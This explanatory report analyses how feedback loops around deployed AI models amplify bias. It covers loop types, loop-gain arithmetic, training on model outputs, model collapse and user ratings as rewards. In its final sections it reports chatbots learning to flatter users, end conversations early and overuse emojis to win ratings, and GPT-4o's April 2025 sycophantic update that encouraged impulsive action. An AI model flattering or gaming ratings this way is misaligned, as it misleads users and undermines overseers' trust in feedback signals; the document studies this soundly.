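# How feedback loops and incentives around deployed AI systems amplify harm

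## What a feedback loop around a deployed model is

In a feedback loop around a deployed AI model, the model's output changes what the same model later receives or learns from. The output may return as training data, as a user's rating or as an entry in a record, or it may change who uses the system. Much of the early research dealt with software that predicts and ranks, such as programs that direct police patrols, approve loans or recommend news. Models that generate text and images now have similar roles, and their output can return in more ways. The main concern is bias, meaning a systematic difference in how a system treats or portrays groups, or a systematic lean in its answers. A loop can enlarge a bias that is too small to notice in a single output.

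Suppose, for example, that a voice assistant understands native speakers well and non-native speakers badly, and some of the non-native speakers give up on it. The company then retrains the recogniser on recordings from its remaining customers. These contain fewer foreign accents than the earlier training data, and more people leave. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) sets out this mechanism formally. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) adds that the company may struggle to detect it, because the recogniser now receives speech from native speakers only. Average accuracy among the remaining customers can also go up.

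Researchers have measured the links of this loop separately, and the links vary in strength. *You don't understand me!* (2024) compared commercial recognisers on Swedish and found that error rates were nearly twice as high for non-native speakers as for native speakers when they read sentences aloud, but that two of the systems did about equally badly for both groups in spontaneous speech. Some recognisers now make few mistakes with foreign accents. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) reports that five systems had average error rates between 1 and 14 per cent on English spoken by speakers of Arabic, Chinese and Hindi.

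*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in the United States, a different group from non-native speakers. Almost half (49.8%) said they stop using the technology when it fails to understand them. All of them described themselves as regular users of voice technology, so some of that stopping is presumably temporary. Many altered their speech instead. At the three sites that offered the option, 71% slowed down and 73% spoke louder, so even the recordings a company gets may not contain the dialect as people speak it. Three quarters said they would give voice samples to improve the systems, so a developer who wanted the missing data could probably collect it.

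The evidence for the last link, from lost users to a worse model, comes from simulation. Hashimoto and colleagues had 1,000 online workers copy tweets using autocomplete systems, then asked whether they would keep using the systems. The tweets were in either African-American or Standard American English, and each system was trained on a different mix of data. The researchers simulated the later rounds, in which users leave and the model retrains, because a live experiment would have cost too much.

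### Open loops, closed loops and chains

Control engineers draw a system as blocks joined by arrows. In an open loop, the arrows run only from input to output. In a closed loop, an arrow also runs back, so the output becomes an input to an earlier block. Retraining alone does not close a loop. If a company retrains its speech recogniser every month on a fixed panel of paid speakers, the model changes, but its outputs don't affect who is on the panel. Pagan and colleagues class this as an open loop with memory.

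A closed loop can reinforce a deviation or damp it. In a reinforcing loop, the returning output adds to the original deviation, as when bad speech recognition drives away the speakers whose recordings would have improved it. In a damping loop, the output works against the deviation. For example, if complaints from non-native speakers prompt the company to buy more recordings of them, worse errors bring in more of the data that corrects them. Engineers call reinforcing loops "positive" and damping loops "negative", which many people misread as good and bad. Pagan and colleagues prefer to ask whether the system settles and, if so, in what state, which can be a bad one even if it is stable.

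A one-way chain is easy to mistake for a loop. Suppose a speech recogniser gets a customer's name wrong, a language model copies the wrong name into a summary of the call, and another program files the summary. The error may have got worse on the way, but it doesn't return to the recogniser. If the company later builds the recogniser's vocabulary from its customer files, the chain becomes a loop. Fixing the recogniser stops new errors of this sort in a chain, but in a loop the wrong names still in the files can get back into the repaired recogniser's vocabulary.

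### Where a generative model's output can come back

Developers, the organisations that train models, build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers written by people or other models. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use people's preferences between answers to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people prefer. The reward model's score is the reward signal, which is used in training to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Lambert also describes a newer stage in which the rewards come from tasks with checkable results. A deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, then connects it to customers,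 documents and often a memory of past conversations.

Output can re-enter at every one of these points.

- In pre-training it can return through the web and through synthetic data, meaning training data that a model produced. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company's crawler gathered pages from about March 2013 to May 2026. The last three and a half years of that period follow the release of ChatGPT, so the crawl can pick up text that earlier models wrote. OpenAI also made synthetic data for the model with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.
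- In fine-tuning it can return through conversations. OpenAI may train on exchanges from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, unless users opt out. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists chats and coding sessions that users have permitted it to use, along with data from its own staff's work with unreleased models.
- In RLHF it can return through judgements. People can only judge answers that some model has given. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection", and the Opus 5 summary adds the thumbs buttons that ordinary users press.
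- In use it can return with no training at all, when a model reads back its own earlier notes or retrieves a document that it wrote.

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examines how 32 products ask users for feedback, and points out that providers use the responses, including ratings, to monitor their systems as well as to refine them. A bias in what people like can therefore affect both the model and the measurements used to monitor it.

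These disclosures show that the return paths exist at two leading developers, but they don't include how much data each path carries. A path can also return output without returning much bias, and both companies filter their training data.

### Five kinds of loop

Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops by the part of the system that the output changes. They designed the classification for software that scores, ranks or selects people, and found that its five kinds of loop covered the cases in 24 papers on the subject. It also extends fairly easily to generative models.

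| Loop | What the output changes | Original example | Counterpart for a text or image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system or applies to it | A college admits few applicants from one group, and fewer people from that group apply the next year | A chatbot writes a minority language badly, its speakers leave, and later training data contain less of the language |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinion | An assistant's drafts shift a writer's views, and the writer's next prompts carry the shift |
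| Feature | The record of the person | A borrower repays an approved loan, and the credit score goes up | An assistant stores a wrong guess about a user and reads it back in later conversations |
| Model | Which cases enter the training or test data | A hiring algorithm learns about the people whom the firm hired and nothing about the rest | Users can rate only the pictures that a generator made, and the next version trains on those ratings |
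| Outcome | The result that later serves as the correct answer | A lender charges a supposedly risky borrower more interest, which makes default likelier | A flattering answer earns a better rating than its content deserves, and the rating steers the next round of training |

The individual and feature loops look alike from outside because both end with different data about the same person, but only the individual loop changes the person. Correcting the record therefore undoes a feature loop but doesn't reverse a change in someone's opinions. The higher interest rate harms the borrower either way, but it forms an outcome loop only if the lender uses the default again, for instance as training data.

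Several loops can run in one product. All five can occur in lending and, plausibly, in a popular chatbot. People may also respond strategically, creating what Pagan and colleagues call adversarial loops. An applicant might cram for an entrance test, which changes their record without making them a better student, or study the subject, which does make them a better student. A job-seeker who words a CV to score well with a language model is changing only the record.

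The evidence for these counterparts in generators is uneven. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) describes users rewarding stereotyped outputs until the model learns to reproduce them, but it presents this as a possible consequence and does not measure it. The evidence for the model loop is stronger where a model trains on its own output. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which political bias grew from round to round even when model collapse, the general decay that such training can cause, was under control.

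To see what each loop does, Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users and one item to recommend. In the sampling version, users who did not get the recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was then larger. The two groups began almost equal in size, but one had less interest in the item on average. After 10,000 steps, that group had shrunk from 504 users to 89, and it stayed at that size. In the individual version, users' interests moved towards the item when it was recommended to them and away from it when it was not, so the groups drifted to opposite extremes. The model loop had a milder effect: the software quickly learned to make accurate predictions for the group it recommended to most and took far longer with the other, though its error there eventually approached zero.

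In the simulation, the feature loop removed a bias. The platform initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but each round added accurate information about what people clicked on, and after 50,000 steps the error had almost vanished. This result depends on the simulation's assumption that the new information is accurate. An assistant's memory can also create a feature loop, but the information it adds can be wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that once inferred "likely low income" about someone and carried the inference into every later interaction. The agent came to treat this mistake as an established fact, although it appeared in no original record, because the loop mostly reused the system's own inferences instead of adding new evidence about the person.

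These are all simulations whose rules the researchers chose, so they show what a loop can do but not how often real loops do it.

### Loop gain

How far a bias grows depends largely on one number, the loop gain: the share of a bias present in one round that comes back in the next. A round might be one retraining or one release. Write b for the bias, g for the gain and s for the new bias that each round adds from outside the loop:

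b(next) = g × b(now) + s

If g is between 0 and 1, the bias rises towards a limit of s / (1 − g), where the amount that fades each round equals the amount added. Suppose s is 2 percentage points and the bias starts at zero.

| Gain | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | settles at 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 13.0 | settles at 20 |
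| 1.1 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 31.9 | never settles |

A feedback loop can do damage even if the bias eventually levels off. At a gain of 0.9, the bias levels off at ten times the amount added each round. It is hard to tell from a short trial whether the bias will level off, because after three rounds the loop that will and the one that never will are only about one point apart. A damping loop, which counteracts bias, has a negative gain. At g = −0.5, the bias settles at 1.3 points, below the 2 points added each round.

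This is a teaching model. In the last row, the bias passes 100 points by round 19, which is impossible for a difference between two percentages. Real loops level off, and their gain changes with the size of the bias, the mix of data and the people involved. We usually can't measure g directly in a running system.

Hashimoto and colleagues, however, give a rigorous test with a similar threshold at 1. They take the matrix that carries a small disturbance in the balance between groups of users into the next round, and find the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. The disturbance dies out if this value is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In one of their examples, a model must serve two groups with a single number. One group wants −1, the other wants +1, and a user's loss is the squared distance between the number they want and the number the model gives. Each round, a fraction e^(−loss)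 of users stays and equal numbers of newcomers join each group. When the groups are the same size, the best number is 0, so everyone has a loss of 1 and about 37% stay.

If one group gains a few members and the other loses as many, the best number moves slightly towards the larger group. That group's loss falls, so more of its members stay. Of the original surplus, a share of 0.37 returns because those people remain, and another 0.74 returns because the model has moved closer to their group. The total is 1.10, which is more than 1, so the surplus grows. A system that began fair, with no prejudice in its design, therefore drifts away from fairness after the first random fluctuation.

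### When a rise in bias counts as amplification

Amplification means that a measured bias rises above its level in the original data, people or model. To show amplification, a study needs a baseline, the same measure throughout and a comparison without the loop.

The baseline is the level of harm before any of the model's output has fed back into it. Without a baseline, we can't tell whether a feedback loop amplified a chatbot's bias or the chatbot kept the bias of its first training data, which is a different fault.

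The measure has to stay the same because the loop can alter the test as well as the model. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review that uses the same five loops, notes that evaluation becomes more biased when the system's own feedback enters the test set. For example, if the company tests the speech recogniser on current customers, its score improves as the people it serves worst leave. The review also distinguishes tests on static data, which can find a bias, from live or simulated evaluation over time, which can show the bias growing. Before release there is no history to evaluate, so developers have to simulate the rounds or search the design for return paths, as hazard analysis does.

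The comparison is the easiest step to skip, but data also drift for reasons unrelated to a model. Pagan and colleagues mention pandemics and financial crises. Suppose the recogniser's error rate was 10 points higher for non-native speakers than for native speakers at launch, and 14 points higher two years later on the same recordings. Suppose the company had also kept a twin, retrained on the same schedule with speech from a paid panel whose mix of accents never changed, and the twin's gap had widened to 13 points. Then the loop accounts for about one of the four added points, and the other three came from something else, perhaps a new design that suits native speech better.

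## Model outputs that become training data

A program that suggests tags for photographs might often tag female doctors as nurses. Some people accept the suggested tags when they post a picture, and others write their own. When the developer next collects tagged photographs from the web to retrain the program, the data includes its old mistakes, which look just like the tags that people wrote. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) uses this example to work out how far a bias can grow when a model's output returns as training data. The analysis covers any model that produces an answer for a given input, including a language model that finishes a sentence.

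### The data feedback procedure

Taori and Hashimoto run the loop in rounds:

1. The developer trains a first model on human-labelled examples.
2. Once the model is in use, people label m new examples by hand and the model labels another k.
3. The developer adds these m + k examples to the existing dataset, trains a new model on all of it and releases that model.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, with the newest model doing the labelling.

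Nothing leaves the dataset, and the new photographs always come from the same mix as the old ones. Any lasting change in the data therefore comes from the model's labels.

Suppose a dataset contains only pictures of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them labeled "nurse", and nothing in a picture shows whether the woman is a doctor or a nurse. A model that always picks the more likely label will label every woman a nurse. If it labels as many new pictures as the dataset already contains, and these are added to the dataset, the share labeled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that instead samples labels in proportion to their frequency will label two thirds of the new pictures "nurse", which keeps the share at 67%.

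However, the sampling model is right only 56% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3), while the model that always answers "nurse" is right 67% of the time. A developer who selects for accuracy will therefore choose the model that amplifies the bias.

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and its developer faces the same choice when deciding how to turn those probabilities into text. Sampling picks words roughly in proportion to their probabilities. Beam search builds several candidate sentences at once and returns the most likely one, so it behaves more like the model that always answers "nurse".

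### How far the bias can grow

The size of the effect depends on how closely a model reproduces the bias in its training data. Taori and Hashimoto use δ for the largest average difference between the bias of a model's output and the bias of its training data, however that data is labeled. A perfect sampler has a δ of zero. In the example above, the model that always answers "nurse" is already 33 points away from its data.

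Their theorem then sets a ceiling. In any round, however late, the model's average bias differs from the bias of the original human data by at most

(m + k)/m × δ

If δ is 2 percentage points and each round adds 800 human examples and 200 model examples, the ceiling is 1,000/800 × 2, or 2.5 points. With 200 human and 800 model examples, it is 1,000/200 × 2, or 10 points. The possible drift is four times as large, even though the model is equally faithful and the dataset grows at the same speed in both cases. If people add no new labels, m is zero and the formula gives no ceiling.

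The formula is the loop-gain limit, s / (1 − g), in another form. In the long run, model-labelled examples make up a share k/(m + k) of the dataset. This share is the gain g, because it is the fraction of the previous bias that returns in the next round. Each retraining adds at most δ, which acts as s. In the two cases above, the gain is 0.2 and 0.8. Because old examples stay in the dataset, each round shifts the dataset less than the one before, and the bias approaches its limit more slowly than in the simple teaching model.

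The theorem assumes that people keep labelling exactly as they did before the model existed, that the mix of inputs stays the same, that δ doesn't rise as the dataset grows, and that a single model produces all the machine labels. Taori and Hashimoto also keep the human and model shares constant in their experiments, although they expect the model share to jump when a product such as ChatGPT arrives. The formula doesn't account for people choosing which outputs to post. If they mostly post stereotyped pictures, the returning data will be more biased than the model's average output.

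### Three experiments with the procedure

Taori and Hashimoto first tested a simple image classifier on a dataset in which half the pictures showed dogs. Over about 90 rounds, the share of pictures the model labeled as dogs rose by 0.8 points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Both increases stayed under the ceiling. Accuracy also rose, by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the dataset had grown tenfold, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the shift toward dogs.

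The second model labelled photographs of people doing things such as cooking. In activities that already leaned female, 70% of the people in the data were women, but the model's initial version labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when models supplied 80% of the labels and 95% when they supplied half. In activities that leaned male, women made up 31% of the people in the data, but the share labelled as women fell to under 10%. The theorem was little help here because, with a δ of about 20 points, its long-run ceiling for even the half-human mix is 40 points above 70%, which is more than 100%.

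Most of this amplification happened before any outputs were used as training data. The first model accounted for 20 of the 27 points, and retraining on model outputs added the other seven. A developer could therefore have found most of the problem by testing the first model.

In the third experiment, GPT-2 small, an early language model, completed sentences from a collection that included a good deal of toxic text. Four fifths of each round's new data came from the model. The share of toxic completions began and ended at 14.5% with sampling, but fell to 11.5% with beam search, further from the 23% in the human text. The loop amplified the model's difference from its data, which happened to be harmless in this case because the model's text was less toxic.

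Beam search also produced far more quotation marks than sampling did. Human text averaged 0.1 per completion, while the beam-search model's average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 and the sampling model's from 0.4 to 0.6. The 5.7 exceeds the theorem's ceiling for that round. Taori and Hashimoto estimated δ from the first model alone, which can make it too low, and with beam search, later models may not stay as close to their data as the first one did. The ceiling is therefore a useful guide only for models that behave like samplers.

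### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe a more general decline called model collapse, in which each generation's output pollutes the training data of the next until the models no longer reflect the original distribution. Rare kinds of text disappear first, and later the output as a whole becomes narrower. Suppose that one in a million of the texts a model produces is in a certain dialect, and that a developer trains its successor on a sample of half a million. The sample will probably contain no texts in the dialect, in which case the successor will have no examples to learn it from.

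Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write continuations, trained the next model on those, and repeated the process. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original text. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original text in each generation, performance fell only slightly. They generated the text with beam search, which was the less stable method in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment, so performance may decline more slowly when models generate text by sampling.

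In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models on short children's stories. Error on the original kind of story rose from round to round when each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones. With a larger dataset made up only of model-written stories, error still rose, but more slowly, so the extra volume alone doesn't explain why keeping the old stories helped.

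They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. If new data replace old, error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If data accumulate, the error that round i contributes shrinks as 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded.

The experiment has limits. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories. An image generator in the same study still got slowly worse when trained on accumulated data, and the faces it generated lost details such as glasses.

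Keeping the old data protects less well against bias than against random error, because random errors in different rounds partly cancel, while a bias that always goes in the same direction adds up. A round-by-round version of Taori and Hashimoto's theorem gives a ceiling on this bias. If every round adds as much model output as the original dataset held, and no new human data, the ceiling is δ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), with one more term each round. It is about three times δ after ten rounds and about five times δ after 100, and it grows without limit. The actual bias may stay far below this ceiling, but keeping the old data doesn't guarantee that on its own.

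Researchers disagreed about model collapse partly because they defined it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one case, an image generator's error had doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group of researchers said the model had collapsed because they counted any rise in error as collapse. Another group counted only error that grows without limit, so they took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

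*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) appears to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues because it defines collapse differently. It proves, for simplified models, that some harm persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Context Collapse* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that a synthetic share as low as 0.1% can stop further improvement. A model can stop improving as its dataset grows without its error rising from one generation to the next.

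Later work mostly supports the view that a general breakdown is avoidable. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in a simple statistical model if synthetic data wholly replace real data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes that result. Developers now make synthetic data on purpose, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, and their models have kept improving. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the most alarming predictions unrealistic but still regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat. That loss can harm minority groups most, and an average score may not reveal it.

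A small share of human data is much less reassuring about bias than about collapse. When 1% of the data is human, Taori and Hashimoto's formula gives a ceiling on bias of 100 times δ. A model can avoid collapse and still become far more biased than the people whose data it first learned from.

### Does bias grow before quality falls?

*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) was an early test of how training on model outputs affects groups of people. It used chains of image classifiers, each trained on its predecessor's labels, and chains of image generators, each trained on its predecessor's pictures. Over 40 generations, the classifiers lost 10–15% of their accuracy on coloured digits, and the gaps between groups widened. In a chain that generated celebrity faces, the minority group disappeared.

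The decline showed up only when Wyllie and colleagues tested the classifiers on examples from the original dataset. When they scored each classifier against its predecessor's labels, it appeared almost 100% accurate, with no gap between groups.

Those were image models, and in several of the chains quality and fairness fell together. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether bias in a language model rises before quality falls. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. After this one round of training, the model wrote new biographies in one of two ways. In the seeded version, it continued the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography, so it wrote about half of the average text. In the few-shot version, it saw three real examples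 and wrote a whole biography.

They then trained on the new text for five rounds, using two methods. In regeneration, every round started from the same earlier model, so only the training text changed. Recursive training instead continued from the previous round's model, so changes in the model could also build up.

The researchers measured bias by giving the model human-written biographies that it had not trained on and asking it to choose between the right profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each of the 28 professions, they took the difference between the model's success rates for men and for women. The opportunity gap is the root mean square of these differences, which gives large differences extra weight. They tracked general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing scores about 25%.

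The table compares recursive training with a control that kept training on the human biographies. Each cell gives the opportunity gap in points, then the MMLU score.

| Rounds after the first training | Human text only | Seeded model text | Few-shot model text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 / 42.14 | 13.18 / 42.14 | 13.18 / 42.14 |
| 1 | 12.57 / 40.31 | 15.84 / 41.97 | 16.36 / 40.55 |
| 2 | 11.31 / 38.19 | 15.37 / 39.54 | 18.82 / 38.80 |
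| 3 | 12.44 / 36.29 | 15.90 / 35.54 | 15.64 / 29.23 |
| 4 | 12.57 / 34.57 | 20.37 / 33.82 | 13.93 / 26.85 |
| 5 | – | 19.38 / 32.08 | 13.45 / 24.63 |

With seeded text, the gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38 points, and the changes followed familiar stereotypes. When the alternative was "paralegal", the model correctly recognised male attorneys 49 points more often than female attorneys by the last round, up from 20.5. It correctly recognised female nurses 43 points more often than male nurses, up from about 9. These two professions account for about two fifths of the final figure before the square root is taken.

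Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias gets worse before general performance does. The first round supports this, since the gap rose by about three points in both versions while MMLU hardly changed in the seeded version. After that, the order is much less clear. The gap in the seeded version grew most in round four, when MMLU had already dropped by more than six points.

They also point out that perplexity improved throughout, from 16.07 to 10.55 in the seeded version. That is weak evidence of a healthy model, because they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, and model-written text is often easier to predict. Perplexity also improved in the control, to 12.01.

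The control is stronger evidence for their concern than the timing is. After four more rounds of training on human text, the MMLU score had fallen to 34.57, almost as low as the 33.82 with seeded text. Most of the general decline in the seeded version therefore seems to come from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies. The opportunity gap, however, was 12.57 with human text and 20.37 with seeded text, so the model-written text seems to have added a good deal of bias.

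In the few-shot version, by contrast, the gender gap peaked at 18.82 in round two and then fell to 13.45, close to where it started. This was hardly a recovery, because by then the model was doing no better than guessing on MMLU. It had also got worse at recognising professions, and the gap can be small when a model makes many errors for both men and women.

Regeneration avoided most of the general decline, with final MMLU scores of 39.14 for seeded text and 37.31 for few-shot text. The gaps ended at 17.92 and 18.90, respectively. With seeded text, nearly all of the rise in the gap came in the first round, which looks more like a bias that levels off than one that keeps growing.

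The results are noisy, too. The difference for physicians went from 5 to 44 to 12 points over the last three seeded rounds. Other tests of bias gave conflicting results. With seeded recursive training, bias doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 on SoFA, which compares how likely a model finds the same stereotype about different groups. But it fell from 57.8% to 55.6% on CrowS-Pairs, which counts how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a matching one. Half a billion parameters is also tiny compared with current leading models, whose developers filter their data as well, so we can't use these figures to estimate how large the effect would be in a commercial chatbot.

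Feeding a model its own text can also reduce bias. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, gave Gemma-2-2b-it, another small model, its own outputs as prompts for three rounds. On a measure of how closely each text resembled typical "male" or "female" examples, a low starting bias rose from 0.080 to 0.109 and a high one fell from 0.273 to 0.203. Both moved towards what seems to be the model's own level. But when they counted stereotyped pairings of pronouns and jobs, the low starting bias rose from 0.200 to 0.342 and the high one barely changed.

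Kattamuri and colleagues never retrained the model, so its own level couldn't change. A feedback loop through training data is more worrying than one through prompts because retraining can change that level.

### How much model-written text returns, and what limits its effect

Applying Taori and Hashimoto's formula to a commercial model requires knowing how much of its new training data came from people, which developers' public summaries don't disclose. The age of the data also matters. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Even if Meta had kept every old token, about 87% of the larger dataset would have been new. Old human text can therefore become a small part of the dataset without anyone deleting it, and who wrote the recent part matters most.

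The most dependable remedy is to keep adding human data. By the formula, raising the human share of new data from 10% to 50% lowers the ceiling from ten times δ to twice δ. Wyllie and colleagues found that a half-and-half mixture greatly slowed the decline in their chains. But the loop can distort human data too. In their simulation, groups that the model served badly also became rarer in the real half of the data, as happens when a speech recogniser drives away speakers with foreign accents. A developer would need to recruit people from those groups or keep data from before the model's release.

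A developer can also reduce δ by sampling, which lowers accuracy somewhat. For beam search, Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2 five times as long, until it had largely fitted its training data, because such models tend to reproduce the proportions in their data. With the longer training, the average number of quotation marks after the last round was 0.8 instead of 5.7. But the text was also less coherent, and the share of five-word sequences that matched the training data rose from 11% to 25%, which few developers would accept in a product.

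Rebalancing the training data targets the bias directly. Wyllie and colleagues made the groups in each training batch more equal in size, which narrowed the gaps in most of their classifier chains. The method failed on a set of faces from seven racial groups because the first generator produced too few faces from six of them to rebalance the batches. Kattamuri and colleagues added a gender-swapped version of each gendered prompt, such as "male nurse" and "female engineer". A classifier trained on the resulting text showed 91% less bias on average, but only 32% less where the starting bias was highest.

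Filtering is meant to keep model output out of the dataset. *Context Collapse* recommends identifying synthetic text by its origin, and Taori and Hashimoto suggest watermarks (hidden statistical marks in a model's output) and better detectors. They also tested a cruder filter that drops the examples the model was least confident about. Dropping 20% of examples this way nearly eliminated the growth in quotation marks, but toxicity still drifted from its level in the human data.

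Screening for harmful content can't replace any of these measures, because a biased dataset may contain no harmful text at all. If a dataset contains a thousand biographies of female nurses and none of male nurses, each biography may be unobjectionable, and a filter that checks one text at a time can't detect the imbalance. Screening can also miss problems other than bias. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

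## User ratings that become rewards

A developer can train a reward model on many users' thumbs-up ratings, then use its scores to train a chat model through reinforcement learning. A rating can therefore change the chat model even if that model never learns to copy the rated answer. After the release, people rate the new model's answers, and those ratings can train the next reward model. If users tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, this loop can increase sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

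Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's chatbot as a training reward. Users gave a heart to about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict which answers would get one. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much this prediction counted. Every version gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The researchers assigned users to the three versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

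| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye to people who hadn't finished, sometimes several times in a row, and its tone became more cheerful. Flattery is harder to identify than an early goodbye because it can be hard to tell when cheerfulness has turned into it, and Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy. They found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones and sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals.

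That experiment completed the feedback loop once. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of another Meta model, which plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, the team trained new versions partly on people's conversations with earlier ones. They found user reactions too noisy to be the main reward, so they relied on comparisons by trained annotators and used predicted user reactions only to choose example answers for fine-tuning.

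The twelfth version still went wrong. Its reward score beat its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, which was unusually high, but in only 43.7% on internal traffic. In a live test, people who used it engaged slightly less than before. It also overused emojis. The team changed the annotators' guidelines and the mix of data, and emoji use fell over the next three versions. This damping loop worked because people were counting emojis and watching for a drop in engagement. Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. The team counted that as an improvement, but their measures don't distinguish warmth from flattery.

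### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing it. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. According to the fullest account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

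OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The relative weight of these signals shapes the finished model. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

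Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 1 point higher than a flattering answer, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and ratings have a weight of 0.2, the correction wins by 0.4 points. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points. Training then pushes the model toward flattery, even though neither signal has changed and each may still be useful for most questions.

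Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks. The offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those of behaviour. In an A/B test, which compared the responses of a small number of users given the new model with those of other users, the people using the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it did not yet have a required test for sycophancy before release.

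OpenAI therefore had to choose between good results and a few people's unease. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and so relied on much the same judgements as the new reward signal. A model that had learned to win ratings by agreeing with people would probably do well on it.

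The release finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched early use over the next two days and by Sunday had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its review process. Problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception can now block a launch, even if the evidence is only a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also added sycophancy tests to the deployment process, gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. In its first statement,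 it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Aiming for long-term satisfaction could still favour flattery if people keep enjoying it, as engagement targets can.

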